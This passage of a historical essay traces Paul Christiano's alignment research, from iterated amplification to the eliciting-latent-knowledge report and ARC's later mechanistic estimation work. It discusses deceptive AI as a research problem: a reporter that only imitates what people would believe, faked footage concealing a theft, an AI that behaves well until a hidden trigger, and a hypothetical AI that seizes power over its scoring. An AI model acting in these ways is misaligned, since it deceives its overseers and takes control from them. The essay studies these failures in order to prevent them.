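Shah was puzzled that the essay makes the sequence look like a recent series of discoveries. He recalled that people had raised the translation example in about 2016, and he thought inaccessible information was mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection. He asked what had changed to make Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

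Christiano replied that he could probably think of a failure story for every version of amplification he had come up with. He may have been most optimistic while writing a post about ALBA, an early version of the idea, but he basically had a failure story for it by the time he finished. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it.

The earliest discussion of the translation example that Christiano remembered was at a workshop, which he thought was in 2016. At the time he believed that the learning might happen within amplification, in a huge imagined tree of people consulting one another. The open question was whether the system would stay aligned as it learned. He later came to think that amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a wise set of starting beliefs, and that something else would have to update them on the evidence. Imitative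 generalization divides the work in much the same way. People and their assistants judge which descriptions are plausible, and an automated search fits them to the data.

Until mid-2017, Christiano still thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. He said his views had stopped changing so quickly largely because he moved to applied work in 2016. By early 2018 he thought the approach needed more fundamental additions, and he began discussing this with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate. Irving was never as worried, partly because he wanted a method good enough to work in practice, while Christiano was thinking about the worst case. They could therefore agree about a failure story but disagree about whether it was a reason to look for a new algorithm.

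Christiano said the problem had also taken so long to become clear because in 2016 and 2017 he had only a vague idea of what an overseer would need to know for an AI to be safe in the worst case. He had to work through many examples before he felt confident about it.

This account can be reconciled with Christiano's 2020 statement that his essay on inaccessible information did not reflect him "becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification or alignment overall", if his doubts date from early 2018 and the essay only made them public. Dai asked why he had written the essay only a month before he published "Learning the prior", which presented imitative generalization. Christiano answered that the essay discussed the same kinds of hard cases as a post he had written a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant to explain them better. His account of 2016 to 2018 depends mostly on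 his memory, but the earlier post supports the claim that he knew about these hard cases well before 2020.

### Why he left OpenAI

Christiano told Shah that he had "definitely not" left OpenAI because he had lost faith in amplification. He had stopped doing theory to help get applied work going, and was now returning to it for a variety of reasons.

Christiano said more about those reasons in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread he ran on 30 April and 1 May 2021. He had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, which he had generally expected to return to at some point. He would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had also left, so he had less reason to stay.

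Christiano continued to support applied work. He thought people might fail at alignment simply by doing a poor job when it mattered most, and that teams working on the most advanced models were the best way to prevent this. If alignment did need big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do this kind of work.

The dates support him, since he stayed for about three years after early 2018, which would be odd if he had left because of his doubts. The doubts do seem to have influenced which problem he chose once he was free to do theory full time. When someone in the thread asked which work he was most proud of, one of his two candidates was a line of theoretical work that began with approval-directed agents (AI systems that do what their overseer would approve of). That work led to iterated amplification, then to a clear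 picture of its limits and to his current project.

### The posts on honest answers

Christiano also mentioned that he had recently come to believe that models that tell people what they want to hear make up a larger share of the long-term problem than he had imagined. He listed two related questions among the main disagreements between researchers: how far AI systems will learn to look good to the people training them, and how alien their knowledge will be. He worked on both in a series of posts between May and July 2021.

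*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI that learns to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just sent $1,000 to someone's bank account. The developers train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will also answer harder ones honestly. Christiano had avoided this approach because he feared the AI would learn to give whatever answer scores well in training.

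Christiano took up eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 partly because many people who were optimistic about alignment expected some version of it to work. Many alignment researchers thought the whole project was hopeless. Before agreeing with them, he wanted to find the simplest case in which honest answers were hard to get. He still believed that developers would also need something like iterated amplification.

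He next looked at what happens when the AI and the people asking the questions understand the world differently. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he describes how an ideal person would answer a question q after making observations ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what a person would observe if s were the real history. The person works out which histories fit the observations and how likely each one is, then uses this to answer the question. For example, if the question is "Is there a cat in the room?", the answer might be that there was one until recently but it has probably left. The rule for answering works on histories described in human terms, so an AI that describes the world in other terms can't use it without a translation.

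Others worked on these problems with Christiano. A collaborator's post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identified many faults in an algorithm he had proposed for getting honest answers and suggested fixes for some of them. Another collaborator spent a week with him on one of the problems from the post about mismatched world models and wrote it up as *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. A note at the top now says that the ELK report has made the write-up obsolete, which directly links the 2021 posts to ELK.

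According to the ELK report, Christiano had been worried that gradient descent might produce an AI that competently pursues goals of its own. He hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such an AI knows without building it. The most obvious difficulty was that people might not be able to use its knowledge even if they had it, because it would be in the AI's terms rather than theirs.

### What amplification is still for

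ARC turned to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) without dropping iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification works, and that AI assistants will do research and report the results as honestly as they can. They focus on ELK because Christiano thought the worst difficulties would remain even then.

They also include amplification in their wider plan for alignment, which they explain with an AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score them from 1 to 10. Cakey eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10. To avoid this, the developers would try to get Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey:

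1. They use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes.
2. The instructions may depend on a model of the world that nobody can read, so they use a solution to ELK to connect it to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. The person and the assistants use this to score possible futures. They favor futures that keep people safe and leave the big decisions to later generations.
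4. The developers train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues thought that ELK contained much of the difficulty of this plan. But the plan also needs amplification, both in the search for instructions and in the scoring, and they acknowledged that there may be no viable way to train such assistants safely. One obstacle, which Christiano had described to Shah, was that amplification and debate would probably not work on a very large argument, even if an AI could memorize all its steps. So even if ELK were solved, the plan would still depend on a method with unsolved problems. They still advised anyone who had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice to push amplification and debate as far as they would go, because better-informed people are more likely to catch a model that gives false answers.

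## The method applied to eliciting latent knowledge, and what came of it

Christiano and colleagues set their game in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the building's machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates it. Its main part, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. As in the earlier camera example, the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

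Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put up a screen that shows it still on its pedestal. People would rate the forecast for this sequence highly, but the predictor could hardly have produced it without predicting that someone would tamper with the camera. To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding the trick.

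A capable enough AI might get around any number of cameras, though adding more might help for a while. Christiano and colleagues thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

### Why easy questions can't separate the two reporters

The builder starts with the naive strategy from the previous section and trains the reporter only on situations that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI could run the vault and tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice.

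The breaker describes a case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables that depend on one another. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is. The builder wants a direct translator, which searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports where it is. Training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that.

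If people correctly label all 10,000 training questions (an invented number, like those in the next two examples), both reporters get a perfect score. When a thief carries off the diamond in full view, both say it is gone. They disagree when the thief hides the theft behind faked footage, but people can't label that case correctly because they don't know about the theft.

Suppose people mislabel one question because a glass copy fooled them. The translator gives the true answer and matches 9,999 of the 10,000 labels. The simulator makes the same mistake as the people and matches all 10,000, so training favors it. If the labels were perfect, both would match all 10,000, and training would favor neither.

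The builder can get better labels by asking a trusted person to plan the tampering and then say what happened. If there are 100 software flaws to exploit, this person might use number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer would get the answer wrong. But training could produce a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws, still using only human knowledge. It would do as well as the translator in training but miss an attack that relies on undiscovered physics.

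AI assistants and imitative generalization could provide even better labels, but they fail in the worst case for the reasons in the previous section. That left the builder with ontology identification, the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones. Christiano and colleagues said this might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%, since a real predictor could also contain learned goals or learning processes of its own.

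### Penalizing the human simulator

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can look for some other difference to penalize. They would train the reporter to minimize:

total = question loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the labels contain no errors, the reporters have equal question losses, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

The builder first tries penalizing complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, which might take 1,000 lines of code. The translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. With 50 concepts at two lines each, it needs 100 lines, so the penalty strongly favors it.

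The breaker then makes the predictor's model of the world larger and more remote from human concepts. It might describe the room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. The simulator stays at 1,000 lines because the people it simulates haven't changed. The translator becomes longer than the simulator once each concept takes more than 20 lines to translate, and at 30 lines per concept it needs 1,500.

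The builder can train a separate reporter to answer only the question about the diamond. The translator then has to translate just one concept, and it can use up to 1,000 lines to do so before training selects the simulator instead. This makes the breaker's job harder, but a translation has no obvious maximum length. The physical world has only finite complexity, but Christiano and colleagues expected other mismatches to lengthen the translation in the same way.

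Next the builder penalizes computation time. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Suppose the simulator always needs a million steps, and the translator has to read one in every million of the predictor's variables, at one step each:

| Variables in the predictor | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps |
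|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 trillion | 10 million | 1 million |

The translator is cheaper up to a trillion variables and more expensive after that.

This time the builder has a good reply, because the number of steps the simulator needs may not stay fixed. If some training questions are so hard that the simulator needs 100 million steps, the translator needs fewer even in the last row, since the predictor has already done the hard part. The breaker then has to argue that the training questions are easy enough for the simulator. Adding harder questions may not help, because some, such as those about an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters.

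Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

They also tried three other penalties:

- **Reading late results.** The developers penalize a reporter for using the last things the predictor works out, such as the final footage, but a bad reporter can say the diamond is safe as soon as it finds that people will believe so.
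- **Working with many predictors.** A simulator should work with any predictor that produces footage, so the developers penalize that flexibility, but a bad reporter can memorize a simple predictor and talk nonsense when attached to any other.
- **Inconsistent answers.** The developers compare answers across many situations, but a bad reporter can look for a set of false answers that fit together.

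Christiano and colleagues called their argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight". They had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the translator. No strategy survived these rounds of the game, but by the end they were no longer sure that ELK posed a fundamental difficulty at all.

### The forecasts and the prize

In December 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture. His co-authors held different views. The 50% estimate is about whether a solution exists, so failing to find one for years doesn't show that it was wrong. It also covers a narrower problem than his 25–50% estimate for alignment as a whole.

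The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the ELK report in *ARC's first technical report*, and said there that the ELK report's main contribution was to offer many possible approaches and explain more precisely why the problem seems hard. ARC then ran a prize contest in early 2022. One participant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. Junior researchers held weekend retreats on the problem and discussed training strategies over lunch.

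The participant mostly valued seeing the builder and breaker at work. Explaining why a particular strategy might produce a dishonest reporter made the difficulty of alignment much clearer. But many people didn't understand what else they would have to solve after ELK, and the reasons for focusing on the worst case didn't convince the participant. Ranking proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster seemed more natural to the participant.

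Another reviewer, writing after the prize, believed that ELK was still an open problem. Even measuring progress on it remains difficult. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, listed ELK among the tasks that are hard to supervise. They contrasted it with ten problems, including deception, that public benchmarks can measure, and tested AI agents on those ten. The agents proposed training methods and tried them in runs of about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

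A perfect score on questions with known answers would not meet Christiano's standard, because the human simulator also answers correctly wherever people can tell what is true.

### From asking a model to explaining it

ARC's later work includes another way to detect a theft, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Normally the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If developers could explain how it reaches that forecast, they might notice when it reaches the same forecast for another reason, such as a hacked camera.

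It is the part of ARC's plan closest to ELK, and ARC has mostly set it aside. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, wrote that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work.

Most of the recent work is about estimating how often a network will do something catastrophic. Developers could run the network on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but they would probably see none if catastrophes are very rare. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, give an example in which a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million:

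10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

A person could understand this example, but Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to understand the structure of a real network. They imagine a formal explanation, perhaps as large as the network itself, that an algorithm reads to produce the estimate. This avoids having to translate everything into human concepts, which had caused so much trouble in ELK.

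ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation with a random input, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start from the assumption that the scores are independent and average zero. The 1,000 results then give no information about the other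 numbers, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

This method could do very badly if the assumption is wrong. ARC claims that the failure would then have some explanation, which one could give to the estimator to correct it.

So far the results mostly concern networks that haven't learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for simple networks with random weights. When the networks are wide, the method estimates their average output more accurately than sampling does, and it doesn't need to run them. Hilton compares this to part of the first step in a proof by induction and expects the next step, which deals with training, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions to random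 logic puzzles, but these have no learned parameters either. A network that deceives people would have learned to do so, so these results don't yet cover it.

### Objections from a former colleague

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, wrote three posts about obstacles to its plans. Hilton (2025) recommended them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

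Matolcsi doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities of the rare events that matter. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words and trying to estimate the probability that it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways.

He also repeated an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody can yet factor. Those factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that people construct beforehand, so training against the estimate would barely affect the AI's plan. Matolcsi said that ARC acknowledged this problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but he knew of no proposed solution.

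ARC usually answered such doubts by saying that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself "knows". After a year, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this meant. If it meant extracting the probability that a scheming AI has in mind while it plans, he thought ARC was more or less back to trying to solve ELK.

Winer noted that the posts came out before much of what ARC now considers central. His Alignment Research Center overview explains more clearly how an estimate could keep up with the model. Developers would watch all of training and add each new thing the model learns to the explanation. If a plan for a coup relied on a scientific fact unknown to people, the estimator would have that fact too. This is a better answer than the slogan about what the model knows, but still only a plan. Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding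 structure and giving it to an estimator, and said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Christiano's return to ARC

In August 2026 Christiano announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

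Christiano described two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds the complicated behavior of neural networks, can also find the explanations. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

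Overall, he gave ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. This isn't comparable to his 50% from 2021, which was the chance that a solution to a different problem exists, with no deadline for finding it. He thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant probability it would find out within 6–12 months, or by about August 2027.

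Christiano also revisited a 2016 essay in which he had tried to describe what transformative AI would look like. He still thought it described 2026 well, but said he had underrated scientific understanding and focused too much on new methods. He now thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a small part left for projects like ARC's.

A commenter objected that existing methods can't "break down" later when they already fail to align current systems. Christiano explained that he meant the point at which people can no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He thought developers could push existing methods much harder before then. He considered this one of the main arguments against working at ARC, since a takeover might well result from people applying workable methods badly. The commenter still saw no deployed method with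 a chance of scaling much further. If the commenter is right, a backup matters more than it would under Christiano's figures, though that doesn't make ARC's own bets more likely to succeed.

ARC may not have much time. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.

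On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger version of the matching sampling principle had failed. With random sampling, the expected squared error after n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Adding up these errors gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the total finite. If true, the conjecture would have given ARC an exact property to search for in place of the vague word "mechanistic".

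ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months and was about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The researchers checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, and they regard it as only a small setback for that principle.

Hilton and colleagues, who had spent about a person-year on the problem, called choosing it a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.
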